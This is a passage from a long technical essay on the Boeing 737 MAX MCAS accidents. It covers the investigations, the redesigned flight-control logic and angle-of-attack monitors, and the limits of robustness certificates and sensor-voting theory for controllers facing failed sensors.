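In the simulator, Boeing tested an unintended activation by moving the stabiliser directly, at the same rate and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the column grow heavy and watch the nose drop. But according to the NTSB, Boeing did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, so the tests had no stick shaker and no warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots therefore did not have to identify several problems at once, as the accident crews did.

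A single false angle-of-attack reading reliably sets off the same group of alerts, so Boeing could have produced them all by feeding that reading into the simulator. Boeing needed to test only that combination of alarms, though it would be impossible to test every combination an airliner can produce.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the simulator also did not reproduce the forces on the real manual trim wheel. A pilot using the simulator could not have discovered the problem that the crew of Ethiopian 302 had with the wheel.

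In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to:

1. Have Boeing reassess the MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same for all other airliners certified in the US.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the problem.
4. Develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses.
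5. Write those methods into its rules and guidance.
6. Set standards for diagnostic tools that help crews see which failure matters most.
7. Require such tools on airliners.

The NTSB relied on accident data and earlier research rather than experiments of its own. These showed that competing alerts can narrow a pilot's attention and delay the right response. The NTSB also compared the MAX accidents with Air France 447, whose crew saw a series of fault messages but no clear direction to the right procedure. The fourth recommendation addressed a problem known since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

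### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Investigators from Ethiopia, the US and France agreed that a false angle-of-attack reading caused MCAS to push the nose down on Ethiopian 302. They disagreed about why the sensor failed and how much the crew's actions contributed to the crash.

The Ethiopian final report of December 2022 named the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. It attributed the sensor failure to electrical faults that dated from the aircraft's production, and pointed to intermittent electrical and instrument problems in the four months after delivery. It also criticised the lack of information given to pilots about MCAS.

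The NTSB replied that the evidence did not support an electrical fault. Its explanation, a probable bird strike, seems better because it accounts for both the sudden jump in the reading and the anti-ice warning seconds later. Earlier electrical problems elsewhere on the aircraft do not show that the sensor's wiring failed at that moment.

The NTSB said that the Ethiopian investigators had not examined the pilots' performance and teamwork in enough depth. It argued that the pilots could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that Boeing had sent airlines information about the fault four months earlier. France's BEA criticised the crew's handling of thrust and trim, and thought that poor coordination had contributed to the accident even before MCAS first activated.

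The Ethiopian side can credibly answer part of this criticism because the crew promptly used the cut-out switches, as the new instructions required, although they later restored the power.

The NTSB's criticism of the crew is compatible with its 2019 recommendations. Even if a crew could save an aircraft by doing everything correctly, a manufacturer should not assume that every crew will. The crew's mistakes on flight 302 are important evidence for pilot training, and they are also evidence that the assumptions about pilots behind Boeing's rating of MCAS were wrong.

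### The FAA's 2024 rule

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, published on 27 August 2024, revised the rules for assessing systems on large airliners. The rule took effect on 26 September, according to the WTO's *Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade*. It makes the requirements more consistent between systems such as flight controls and engines, and puts the hazardous rating into the regulation itself. It applies to newly certified aircraft, according to AINonline's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024).

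Its main target is latent failures, which stay hidden until a test or a second failure reveals them. Suppose that a backup sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. A fault then stays hidden for 500 hours on average, so at any moment there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that the backup is already broken. If the main sensor has the same failure rate, the probability that it fails in a given hour with no working backup is

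0.005 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁸

This is 500 times the probability that two independent sensors fail in the same hour. *System Safety Assessments* (Federal Register, 2022), the FAA's proposal for the rule, called the most dangerous case a "Catastrophic Single Latent Failure Plus One", meaning a hidden failure that becomes catastrophic when another failure occurs. Manufacturers now have to limit the likelihood of such combinations.

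An industry working group recommended new criteria, and Europe adopted them in October 2003, according to NIST's *FAA Advisory Circular 25.671-1*. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review described the guidance that manufacturers could still use as "geriatric" and urged the FAA to speed up the changes.

The focus on latent failures fits XL Airways 888T better than the MAX. Flight 888T's stall protection had failed without any warning, whereas MCAS could activate erroneously without a second, hidden failure. The rule's strictest requirements apply to failures rated catastrophic, and Boeing had rated erroneous MCAS activation as major because of how it expected pilots to respond.

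## The redesigned 737 MAX and other defences against false sensor data

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. In its original assessment of MCAS, Boeing had counted on pilots to stop a false activation within seconds. For the new design, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The agency also made all the compliance findings itself this time and delegated none to Boeing.

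Boeing kept MCAS and the two angle-of-attack sensors. Like Airbus after Qantas 72, it changed what the computers do with the readings.

### The corrected MCAS

Simplified from the FAA's summary, the new logic works like this:

```
alpha = 0
ready = false

repeat throughout the flight:

    # choose an angle of attack
    if both readings are valid:
        if |left - right| <= 5.5 degrees:
            alpha = middle value of (left, right, alpha)
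        else:
            do not use the readings
            if flaps are up and this lasts for a set time:
                switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight
    else if only one reading is valid:
        alpha = that reading

    # allow one activation per high-angle event
    if flaps are up and autopilot is off:
        if alpha < reset_threshold:
            undo any MCAS movement made since the pilot last trimmed
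            ready = true
        if ready and alpha > threshold(Mach):
            allowance = table(alpha, Mach)      # at most 2.5 degrees
            ready = false
        if alpha > threshold(Mach) and allowance is not used up:
            move stabiliser nose-down, pausing while a pilot trims
            # after a pause, continue only if alpha is still rising

    # protect the pilots' elevator control
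    if stabiliser is too far from its position at the first activation:
        switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight
```

The main differences from the original are:

| | Original MCAS | Corrected MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Both, while both readings are valid |
| Large disagreement | Not checked | MCAS switches off |
| Condition for starting | Angle above the threshold | Angle rises from below the threshold to above it, with flaps up and autopilot off |
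| After a pilot trims | A full new command five seconds later | At most the unused part of the same command |
| Total movement | Commands add up | MCAS switches off at a set distance from the starting position |

When MCAS switches off, a light marked SPEED TRIM FAIL comes on. The crew does not have to respond, and FAA flight tests confirmed that the aircraft flies safely without MCAS.

The limit of 5.5 degrees allows for manufacturing tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose.

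Smaller errors go to the middle-value rule, which compares the two readings with the computer's own previous result. The FAA gives its purpose as reducing the effect of a reading that oscillates, but it also helps with a constant error. Suppose the left sensor reads 5 degrees too high and the right one is correct:

| Right (true angle) | Left | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 7° | 0° | 2° |
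| 6° | 11° | 2° | 6° |
| 3° | 8° | 6° | 6° |
| 0° | 5° | 6° | 5° |

The result rises with the correct sensor's reading and lags behind it on the way down. It never exceeds the highest true angle the aircraft has reached, so a sensor with this error cannot trigger MCAS in ordinary flight. A sensor that reads too low would delay MCAS when it is needed, which matters less.

The last part of the logic limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total. Boeing set this limit so that pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column, without using the trim or cut-out switches. Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect the aircraft ever to reach this limit.

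### Each computer checks the other

While reviewing MCAS, Boeing and the FAA found another possible cause of a runaway stabiliser. A very unlikely fault inside a flight control computer, such as the failure of a single chip, could produce a false trim command that the pilots would have to stop quickly.

Each of the two flight control computers now calculates the command that the other should be giving. If the calculated and actual commands differ for a total of one second, the computer that detects the difference takes over the trim and blocks the other's commands. MCAS can move the stabiliser 0.27 degrees in that time. Airlines may no longer carry passengers if either computer is out of order.

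This check cannot reveal a false angle of attack. The standby computer switches to the same data as the active one, so if the data are false, both calculate the same wrong command. If they used separate data, two working computers could disagree. During one test flight, differences between their inputs turned on a warning light, and Boeing had to revise the software.

### The accident readings under the new logic

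On Lion Air 610, the two sensors differed by 21 degrees from the take-off run onwards. The new monitor starts working when the flaps retract, which is when MCAS first moved the stabiliser on that flight. The computer would have rejected the readings immediately and switched MCAS off after the set time, so MCAS would not have moved the stabiliser. The same would have happened on Ethiopian 302, where the difference stayed well above 5.5 degrees.

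The new condition for starting would probably have prevented both accidents even without the sensor comparison. On Ethiopian 302, the left reading was already very high when the flaps came up and never rose from below the threshold while they were up, so MCAS would not have started. The same is true of Lion Air 610 unless the false reading briefly dropped below the threshold.

If MCAS had started anyway, it could have moved the stabilizer once by up to 2.5 degrees, as in the first activation on Ethiopian 302. But the captain's brief nose-up trim afterwards would not have allowed another full command.

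On the redesigned MAX, the crews would still have had a shaking control column and false speeds and altitudes on the captain's side. AOA DISAGREE now works on every MAX, so they would also have seen a message about the sensors. Boeing also rewrote or added eight checklists. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser now includes two pieces of advice that the crew of Ethiopian 302 needed. It tells pilots to control their speed with the thrust levers, and notes that slowing down makes the trim wheel easier to turn.

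### What two sensors cannot reveal

Let α be the true angle of attack, and let e_L and e_R be the errors of the left and right sensors. The readings are

y_L = α + e_L

y_R = α + e_R

and their difference is

y_L − y_R = e_L − e_R

Subtracting one sensor's reading from the other cancels out the true angle of attack, so the difference does not show which sensor is wrong. A difference of 21 degrees could mean that the left sensor reads 21 degrees too high, that the right one reads 21 degrees too low, or that both are wrong. MCAS can switch off when the sensors disagree, but the stall warning and the airspeed correction still need an angle. On the MAX, a false reading continued to affect both on its own side of the aircraft.

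The comparison cannot detect equal errors in the two sensors, because the difference between their readings is then zero. If both read 21 degrees too high, perhaps because the same workshop calibrated them badly, MCAS probably stays inactive, but only because the readings are already above the threshold when the flaps come up.

A smaller error shared by both sensors could have more effect. Suppose that MCAS starts at 12 degrees and resets at 10, and that both sensors read 8 degrees too high. In fast level flight at a true angle of 1 degree, they read 9, and MCAS is armed. In a turn at a true angle of 5 degrees, they read 13, and MCAS pushes the nose down although the wing is far from a stall. It moves the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees. When the true angle falls below 2 degrees, MCAS moves the stabiliser back, and the next turn can trigger it again. The pilots would feel the column become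 heavy for no apparent reason, but the stabiliser movements would not build up as they did in the accidents. If they did start to build up, the limit on total movement would switch MCAS off while the pilots could still control the aircraft's pitch with the elevator.

That limit does not apply to the other effects of a shared error. Both displays would show similar false airspeeds, as on the Superjet, and none of the disagreement messages would appear.

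MCAS can also end up relying on one sensor again, because if an air data unit marks its reading invalid after an electrical fault, MCAS uses the other sensor alone. The FAA says this keeps a useful function available and that a second independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable. That is reasonable for independent failures, but hail or a flock of birds could damage both vanes. The main protection would then be the limit of one 2.5-degree command.

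Maintenance offers a better defence against a shared offset. Before each MAX returned to service, its operator had to use a fixture to hold both vanes at known angles and check the readings. This test compares each sensor with a known angle instead of with the other sensor, so it works even if both are wrong by the same amount. The sensor's repair manual now also requires a final independent calibration check. Neither test helps if a vane ices up or hits a bird in flight.

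### Estimating the angle without a vane

A computer can also estimate the angle of attack from other measurements. The pitch-angle check that would have exposed the Superjet's error is one method. Another uses the fact that the wing has to carry the aircraft's weight. Below the stall, lift is

L = ½ρV²S · a(α − α₀)

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing area, α₀ the angle at which the wing gives no lift, and a the increase in the lift coefficient for each degree above that. Accelerometers measure the load factor n, which is lift divided by weight W. Setting L = nW gives

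α = α₀ + 2nW / (ρV²Sa)

For example, an airliner might have a mass of 65 tonnes and a wing of 125 square metres, and be flying level at 130 metres per second (about 250 knots) in air of density 1.1 kilograms per cubic metre. If a is 0.09 and α₀ is −2 degrees, its estimated angle of attack is 4.1 degrees. If the left vane reads 25 degrees and the right one reads 4, the left one is almost certainly wrong.

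The estimate is accurate enough to reveal an error of that size, but not a small one. A weight entered 5 per cent too high raises the estimate by 0.3 degrees, and an airspeed reading 10 per cent too low raises it by 1.4 degrees. The values of a and α₀ also change with the flap setting, the Mach number and ice on the wing.

The estimate is least accurate when other sensors fail or the wing stalls. If an iced pitot probe gives a third of the true speed, the estimate jumps to about 53 degrees, even though the vanes may be correct. On the 737, a bad vane also distorts the airspeed on its own side, so an estimate that used that airspeed would partly depend on the sensor it was supposed to check. In a stall, lift no longer rises with the angle, and the formula can give 10 degrees when the true angle is 40. A stall warning should therefore not rely on such an estimate alone.

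The same equation gives an airspeed if the angle of attack is known:

V = √(2nW / (ρSa(α − α₀)))

A computer that suspects both the angle-of-attack vanes and the pitot probes needs other information to estimate angle of attack and airspeed. Stabiliser and elevator positions can help, because in steady flight each setting balances the aircraft at a particular angle of attack for a given centre of gravity. The computer can also use engine thrust and the aircraft's acceleration to calculate drag, which depends on speed.

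Taking the median of the estimate and the two vane readings protects against an error in one vane, but not against the same error in both. In the example, the median of 25, 4 and 4.1 is 4.1, which is right. If both vanes wrongly read 25, the median is 25. To catch an error shared by both vanes, the computer must also treat a large gap between the estimate and both vanes as a fault.

### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

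According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, the European regulator EASA required an enhanced angle-of-attack system, in addition to the corrected MCAS, as part of agreeing to the MAX's return. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* states that an unnamed regulator asked for better angle-of-attack data but did not consider this necessary for a safe return to service. Both accounts can be true if EASA let the aircraft fly on the understanding that Boeing would make the improvement later.

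US law calls the system "synthetic", and Aviation Week describes it as a third source of angle-of-attack data. Both terms suggest a calculated angle like the one above. Boeing's engineers describe something different, a set of five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as it should:

- As the aircraft lifts off, the vane should turn briefly to a high value.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed after take-off, the vane should read near zero.
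- If a vane jumps to a very high value and its anti-ice heater loses current, something has probably hit it.

When a vane fails one of these checks, the software either stops its data from reaching other systems or replaces it with a default value. The pilots see the message AOA FAIL and which side the faulty vane is on. The correction to MCAS changes only how MCAS uses the data, while blocking the bad reading at its source should also prevent the false airspeeds and the shaking column.

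The monitors test each vane separately, so they can identify the bad one and can in principle reject both. Lion Air's sensor would have failed the check after take-off by about 20 degrees. The likeliest explanation for Ethiopian 302, a vane knocked off by a bird, closely matches the kind of fault the last check covers. Two vanes that each read 21 degrees too high should both fail. A shared error of 4 or 5 degrees, like the Superjet's, might pass, depending on how close to zero the reading has to be. It is not clear that these three checks would catch a vane that froze at a normal angle in cruise, as on the two Airbuses.

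Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and the MAX and concluded that the monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack failure they found. The monitors also gave the correct indications when test pilots simulated failures in flight. This is good evidence about the kinds of failure that 737s have had so far, but weaker evidence about rare ones, since angle-of-attack failures are uncommon. If the records contained 25 failures, for instance, a system that misses one in nine would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching them all.

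### Was the 2020 correction enough?

The FAA concluded that the repeated nose-down commands had been by far the largest contributor to the crews' workload, and the only effect of the sensor failure that prevented continued safe flight. It judged that a properly trained crew could manage the remaining effects once those commands were eliminated. It rated a false stick shaker as "major", partly because crews of the 737 NG, which has no MCAS, had coped with similar failures. An independent board of specialists, including some from NASA and the US Air Force, accepted Boeing's changes and found no objective evidence for a more severe rating.

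The FAA also put four airline crews through simulator tests, with scenarios that included a small sensor bias, a 40-degree bias and the loss of a vane on take-off. Unlike Boeing's original tests, these scenarios started from sensor and computer failures. The sample was small. Each crew had to fly at least four of the seven scenarios, so each scenario may have been flown by only slightly more than two crews on average.

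Other regulators were more worried about the stick shaker's noise and distraction. Canada's regulator argued that a constantly shaking column affects pilots' ability to fly safely, and required Boeing to add a way to turn off the shaking, according to Boeing. Foreign authorities had suggested letting pilots pull the stick shaker's circuit breaker. The FAA tried this in 42 simulator runs and rejected it. Pilots could not reach the breaker with their harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave the seat. In another case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but created new hazards that were hard to notice.

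These objections were to the circuit breaker, and the FAA agreed that silencing a false stick shaker was desirable. Boeing has since developed a switch to do this, which pilots can also use if the new monitors fail to detect a bad reading.

The FAA has a strong case that the original accidents could not happen again in the same way, because the new logic blocks the MCAS commands at several independent points. The case for going further is that a false reading still affects other systems in the aircraft, as it did on Ethiopian 302. On that flight, the false angle made the autopilot lower the nose and left the autothrottle without valid commands before MCAS moved the stabiliser.

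### Certification and retrofit

Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests* reported that Boeing had finished the main design review of the system and planned flight tests for 2022. In December 2022, Congress waived a deadline for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 to meet a new standard for cockpit alerts, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. In return, it required airlines to retrofit the safety enhancements developed for the MAX 10, including the angle-of-attack system.

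The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. In its statement on the approval, the FAA (2026) mentions updated flight control software and crew alerts but not the enhanced angle-of-attack system. It certified the MAX 10, which does have the system, on 20 October (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

The second approval triggered the retrofit deadlines described in the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). From October 2027, the agency may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to a MAX unless its design includes both the enhanced system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. From October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them. The deadlines apply to every MAX model, including the MAX 7. The FAA plans to check that operators modify US-registered aircraft in time.

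Boeing had begun installing the necessary wiring in new aircraft before the certification, and it says a retrofit will be available for those in service. Boeing hopes to have European and Canadian approval of the MAX 10 within months, according to Ostrower, in *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in "months"*. US law allows older MAX aircraft to keep flying with the corrected MCAS alone until the 2029 deadline, almost nine years after the FAA first approved the corrected system.

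## Why a proof against small input errors does not cover a failed sensor

Engineers wrote MCAS and the Airbus protections by hand, so they can trace the effect of a false reading through the logic. This is much harder with a learned policy. A policy is a rule that turns an observation, such as a set of sensor readings, into an action. In reinforcement learning, a computer develops the policy by trial and error, usually by adjusting a neural network to earn as much reward as possible. Researchers have found ways to prove that such a policy tolerates false readings, but most of these proofs only cover errors up to a fixed size, and a failed sensor's error can exceed that size.

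### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Let s be the true state of the aircraft and δ the error in the observation, so that the policy receives s + δ. A robustness certificate is a proof that something holds for every error no larger than ε. An action certificate guarantees that the action stays the same:

π(s + δ) = π(s) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the action is continuous, such as an elevator angle, the certificate instead limits how much the action can change. A reward certificate allows individual actions to change but guarantees a minimum total reward over a whole run.

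Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) supplied much of the theory in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In their model, an adversary replaces each observation with the most harmful one from a set of states close to the true state, while the aircraft or robot continues from its true state. They give bounded sensor errors as an example of such a set. They restrict the adversary because the problem can become trivial if it can change observations without limit. The restriction is reasonable for ordinary measurement noise, but it excludes most sensor failures.

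They also proved a limit on how much reward the errors can cost:

loss ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

Here R is the largest reward possible in one step, D is the largest change in the action probabilities an allowed error can cause, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 19,800 × R × D. But no policy can lose more than 200 × R in total, so the formula is informative only if D is less than about 1 per cent.

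Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certified actions by a method called smoothing. The policy adds random noise to many copies of the observation, averages its estimate of each action's value over them, and takes the action with the highest average. A small error in the observation then has only a small effect on the averages. The action cannot change as long as the error is no larger than

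r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, q₁ and q₂ are the average values of the best and second-best actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With noise of 2 degrees and values of 0.7 and 0.5, the certificate covers errors up to about 0.5 degrees. Even values of 0.99 and 0.01 would extend it only to 4.7 degrees. More noise increases σ, but as Wu and colleagues point out, it also brings the two values closer together.

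An action certificate for a whole run is useless if the action could change at even one step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certified the total reward directly. Their guarantee gives the errors of the whole run a single budget B:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B

If the smoothed policy reaches a given reward with probability p when there are no errors, it reaches that reward with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) for any errors within the budget.

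More recent methods give stronger or more detailed guarantees. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to tolerate larger errors and guaranteed up to twice as much reward as earlier methods. They note that the guaranteed reward usually falls rapidly to zero as the permitted error grows. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extended the guarantees to measures that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Training a policy to be cautious generally improved its guarantee, but too much caution made it worse. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses statistics instead of a proof about the policy's inner workings. In one set of tests, it ran each policy 10,000 times at each error setting to judge whether the failure rate was below 5 per cent.

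### A correct certificate that does not help

A toy controller has one angle-of-attack vane and pushes the nose down only if the measured angle is above 14 degrees. If the true angle is 5 degrees, an error of up to 9 degrees gives a reading of at most 14, so the controller correctly does nothing. It therefore has an action certificate with ε = 9, which is a wide margin for a working vane.

If the vane has the same 21-degree offset as the Lion Air sensor, it reads 26 degrees when the true angle is 5, and the controller pushes the nose down. The true angle falls, but the reading stays above 14 degrees until the true angle reaches −7, so the controller keeps pushing at every step until then. The certificate is still correct, but it doesn't apply to an error of 21 degrees.

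The error that the controller tolerates also depends on the true angle. At 12 degrees, an error of just over 2 degrees triggers a false push. At 16 degrees, the controller should push, but an error of −2 degrees prevents it. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) criticises the usual practice of applying one error limit to every state and every measurement, and calculates limits that vary with the policy's sensitivity. Such limits describe the toy controller better than a single number does, but they are still finite.

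More training could not produce a single-vane policy that tolerates the 21-degree offset and still responds to a real stall. Suppose a policy must leave the nose alone at a true angle of attack of 5 degrees and push it down at 16, and that it tolerates errors up to r₁ at the lower angle and r₂ at the higher one. Because the angles are 11 degrees apart, if r₁ + r₂ were 11 or more, some reading would fall within both ranges, and the policy would have to both push and not push. So r₁ must be less than 11 degrees, which is too small to cover the 21-degree offset.

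*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the probabilities of a finished policy's observations can differ from the designer's model before the policy's expected reward drops below a chosen threshold. The researchers had calibration drift and sensor damage in mind, and their method works on problems with tens of thousands of states. Because it limits the change in probabilities rather than the size of the error, it can allow for a huge error if the error is rare. But a permanent offset constantly produces readings that the model treats as nearly impossible, which is about as large a change in probability as there can be.

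### A small constant error can add up over a flight

An error can also stay within the limit at every step and still take the aircraft far off course. Suppose the toy controller also uses its vane to fly level. It measures pitch θ correctly and calculates the flight path angle as θ − y, where y is the vane's reading. If the vane has a constant error e, then y = α + e, and

θ − y = θ − α − e = γ − e

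where γ is now the true flight path angle. The controller holds this result at zero, so the aircraft actually flies at γ = e. An error of 0.5 degrees changes the commanded pitch by only 0.5 degrees, and an action certificate could correctly guarantee this at every step. But at 120 metres per second, the aircraft climbs about 1 metre per second, and after ten minutes it is about 630 metres too high.

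Random errors are much less harmful because they mostly cancel out. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and changed independently every second, the height would typically be off by about 26 metres after ten minutes.

The guarantee from Kumar and colleagues covers the whole run, but a constant error uses up more of its error budget with every reading. An error of c degrees over T readings requires a budget of c√T. At ten readings a second, an offset of 0.1 degrees therefore requires a budget of 7.7 degrees after ten minutes. With noise of 2 degrees, this lowers a guarantee that starts at 99 per cent to 6 per cent. The policy may still work well, but the guarantee no longer gives much reason to think so.

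Researchers can close this gap by analysing the controller and the aircraft's motion together. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple controller steers it along the centreline. The method finds every starting point from which the worst possible sequence of errors could take the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline within 20 seconds. The errors in such a sequence may all point the same way.

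The aircraft was safe from its starting point if the network's errors stayed within limits that covered up to 99.68 per cent of the errors it made on a set of simulated runway images. This is a strong result for a camera that works as it did in the test, but a dirty or broken lens could cause errors well outside those limits.

### A frozen sensor's error grows as the aircraft moves

A vane that freezes at the correct angle has no error at that moment. If it freezes at α₀ and the true angle later is α_t, its error is

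e_t = α₀ − α_t

Suppose the toy controller's vane freezes at 5 degrees and the aircraft then slows down, so the true angle rises. The error stays within 9 degrees until the true angle reaches 14, which is when the controller should start pushing the nose down. If the angle rises by 2 degrees per second, it reaches 14 in four and a half seconds. On XL Airways Flight 888T, the two frozen vanes read about 16 degrees too low at the first stall warning.

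On the Lufthansa A321, the threshold fell below the frozen reading as the Mach number rose. A certificate for a policy like this would have to cover every threshold that could apply during the flight.

Lin and colleagues also analysed an error that grows over time. They modelled a lunar rover that navigates by camera and loses accuracy in the dark. When the rover turns its headlights off, the limit on its position error starts at zero and grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. The method calculates how long the rover can safely drive before it has to turn the headlights back on.

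This works because the rover's computer has a record of when the headlights were last on and a limit on how quickly the error can grow. An aircraft's computer usually has no record of when a vane froze, and the error grows as fast as the angle of attack changes. Regular comparisons with an independent estimate, such as pitch angle minus flight path angle, could serve the same purpose as the headlights.

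### When no policy can be safe

If the toy controller's vane reads 26 degrees, there are at least two explanations:

| | True angle | Vane error | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed vane | 5° | +21° | Leave the nose alone |
| Real stall | 26° | 0° | Push the nose down |

Suppose two true states s₁ and s₂ can produce the same sensor reading y. The controller has only the reading, so its policy π takes the same action, π(y), in both states. Let A(s) be the set of actions that are safe in state s. If A(s₁) and A(s₂) have no action in common, then π(y) is unsafe in at least one of the two states.

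Acting at random does not solve the problem. A policy that pushes the nose down with probability p is wrong with probability p if the vane has failed and 1 − p if the stall is real, so in at least one of these cases it is wrong with probability at least one half. Remembering earlier readings helps only if they differ between the two cases.

Zhang and colleagues built a similar example with three states. The policy that was best with correct observations earned no reward when an adversary mixed them up, while a policy that acted at random still earned some. They also proved that under such errors there is not always a policy that is best in every state, so a designer sometimes has to accept a worse result in one state to get a better one in another.

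This argument leaves designers two options. They can add information that distinguishes the two cases, such as a second sensor, or find an action that is acceptable in both. Boeing used both options in the corrected MCAS, which compares readings from two vanes and limits the total stabiliser movement.

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) turns the second approach into a general method. A computer works out every state that could have produced the readings, then chooses an action that is safe in all of them. If no such action exists, the method cannot keep the system safe.

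### Limiting the number of false sensors

A specification for sensor failures can limit how many sensors are wrong instead of how wrong they are: up to f of the n sensors may report anything at all. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when a computer can still recover the true state. They were concerned with hackers, but their result makes no assumption about why a reading is false. They describe the system as

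x_{t+1} = A x_t

y_t = C x_t + e_t

where x is the state, A describes how it changes from one step to the next, C describes how the sensors respond to it, and e contains the sensor errors. A computer can correct f false sensors after T steps if and only if, for every non-zero z, more than 2f sensors have a non-zero entry in at least one of the vectors

Cz, CAz, …, CA^(T−1)z

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states. A sensor with only zeros in this list gives the same readings for both, so it cannot help tell them apart.

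The number 2f comes from the same ambiguity that made the toy controller fail. Suppose only 2f sensors read differently in states a and b, and half of them give their readings for a and the other half their readings for b. Either half could be the false one, since each contains f sensors. The readings fit both states equally well, so no calculation can decide between them.

If n sensors measure the same quantity and up to f of them are false, recovering the true value requires n > 2f. Tolerating one false vane therefore takes three vanes, and tolerating two takes five. Detecting that some reading is false requires only n > f. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) gives both conditions in a more general form. A computer can recover the true state if it could still work out that state after losing any 2f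 of the sensors, and it can detect false readings if it could do so after losing any f.

Voting among sensors can make the earlier certificate useful again, because it leaves only small errors for the certificate to cover. Suppose the toy controller has three vanes, two accurate to within 1 degree and a third that may report anything. The median of the three is then also accurate to within 1 degree. If the controller uses the median, its certificate for errors up to 9 degrees applies even when the third vane is 21 degrees off.

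The result of Fawzi and colleagues depends on several assumptions:

- The system is linear, and the computer knows exactly how it behaves.
- The working sensors have no noise at all.
- The same sensors are false throughout the period.
- No more than f sensors are false.

Real aircraft do not meet the first two assumptions, but later work has relaxed them. The 2025 work on safety filters extends the method to nonlinear systems, with a test on a simulated vehicle, and other researchers have allowed for noise and imperfect models. When there are many sensors, finding the false ones can take impractically long because the computer may have to try a huge number of combinations. Five sensors form only ten possible pairs, so this hardly matters for an aircraft.

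The last assumption matters most because the guarantee can disappear completely when that assumption fails. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the same assumption to safety monitors for learned controllers in mobile phone networks. It notes that a state estimate may worsen gradually as conditions deteriorate, but a safety guarantee based on that estimate fails all at once.

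### Applying the condition to the accidents

The table counts only the sensors that directly measured the quantity in question:

| Accident | Sensors (n) | False (f) | Enough to detect the fault (n > f)? | Enough to correct it (n > 2f)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302, angle of attack | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Qantas 72, angle of attack | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| XL Airways 888T and Lufthansa A321, angle of attack | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
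| Superjet, angle of attack | 4 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Turkish Airlines 1951, radio height | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Air France 447, airspeed | 3 | 3 | No | No |
| F-35 at Eielson, weight on wheels | 3 | 3 | No | No |

Only Qantas 72 had enough sensors for software to recover the true value by comparing their readings, but Airbus's rule used the readings differently. Having enough sensors therefore doesn't make a design safe unless its voting rule uses them well.

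*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) shows that a majority vote can recover the true state when there are enough sensors, but that with too few, the state with the most votes may be false. The Lufthansa computers rejected the only correct vane in this way.

The computers on Air France 447 detected the fault, although according to the table, three airspeeds alone would not be enough. They had extra information from a check for sudden drops in speed, but that check would not have caught all three probes icing up slowly and equally.

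Other measurements can raise n, the number of values available for comparison, without adding more of the same sensors. On Lion Air 610, an estimate from pitch and flight path would have been a third value for the angle of attack, enough to correct one false vane. On the Superjet, the same kind of estimate would have been a fifth value, enough to correct two false vanes. Flight 888T would have needed that estimate and another based on weight and airspeed to do the same.

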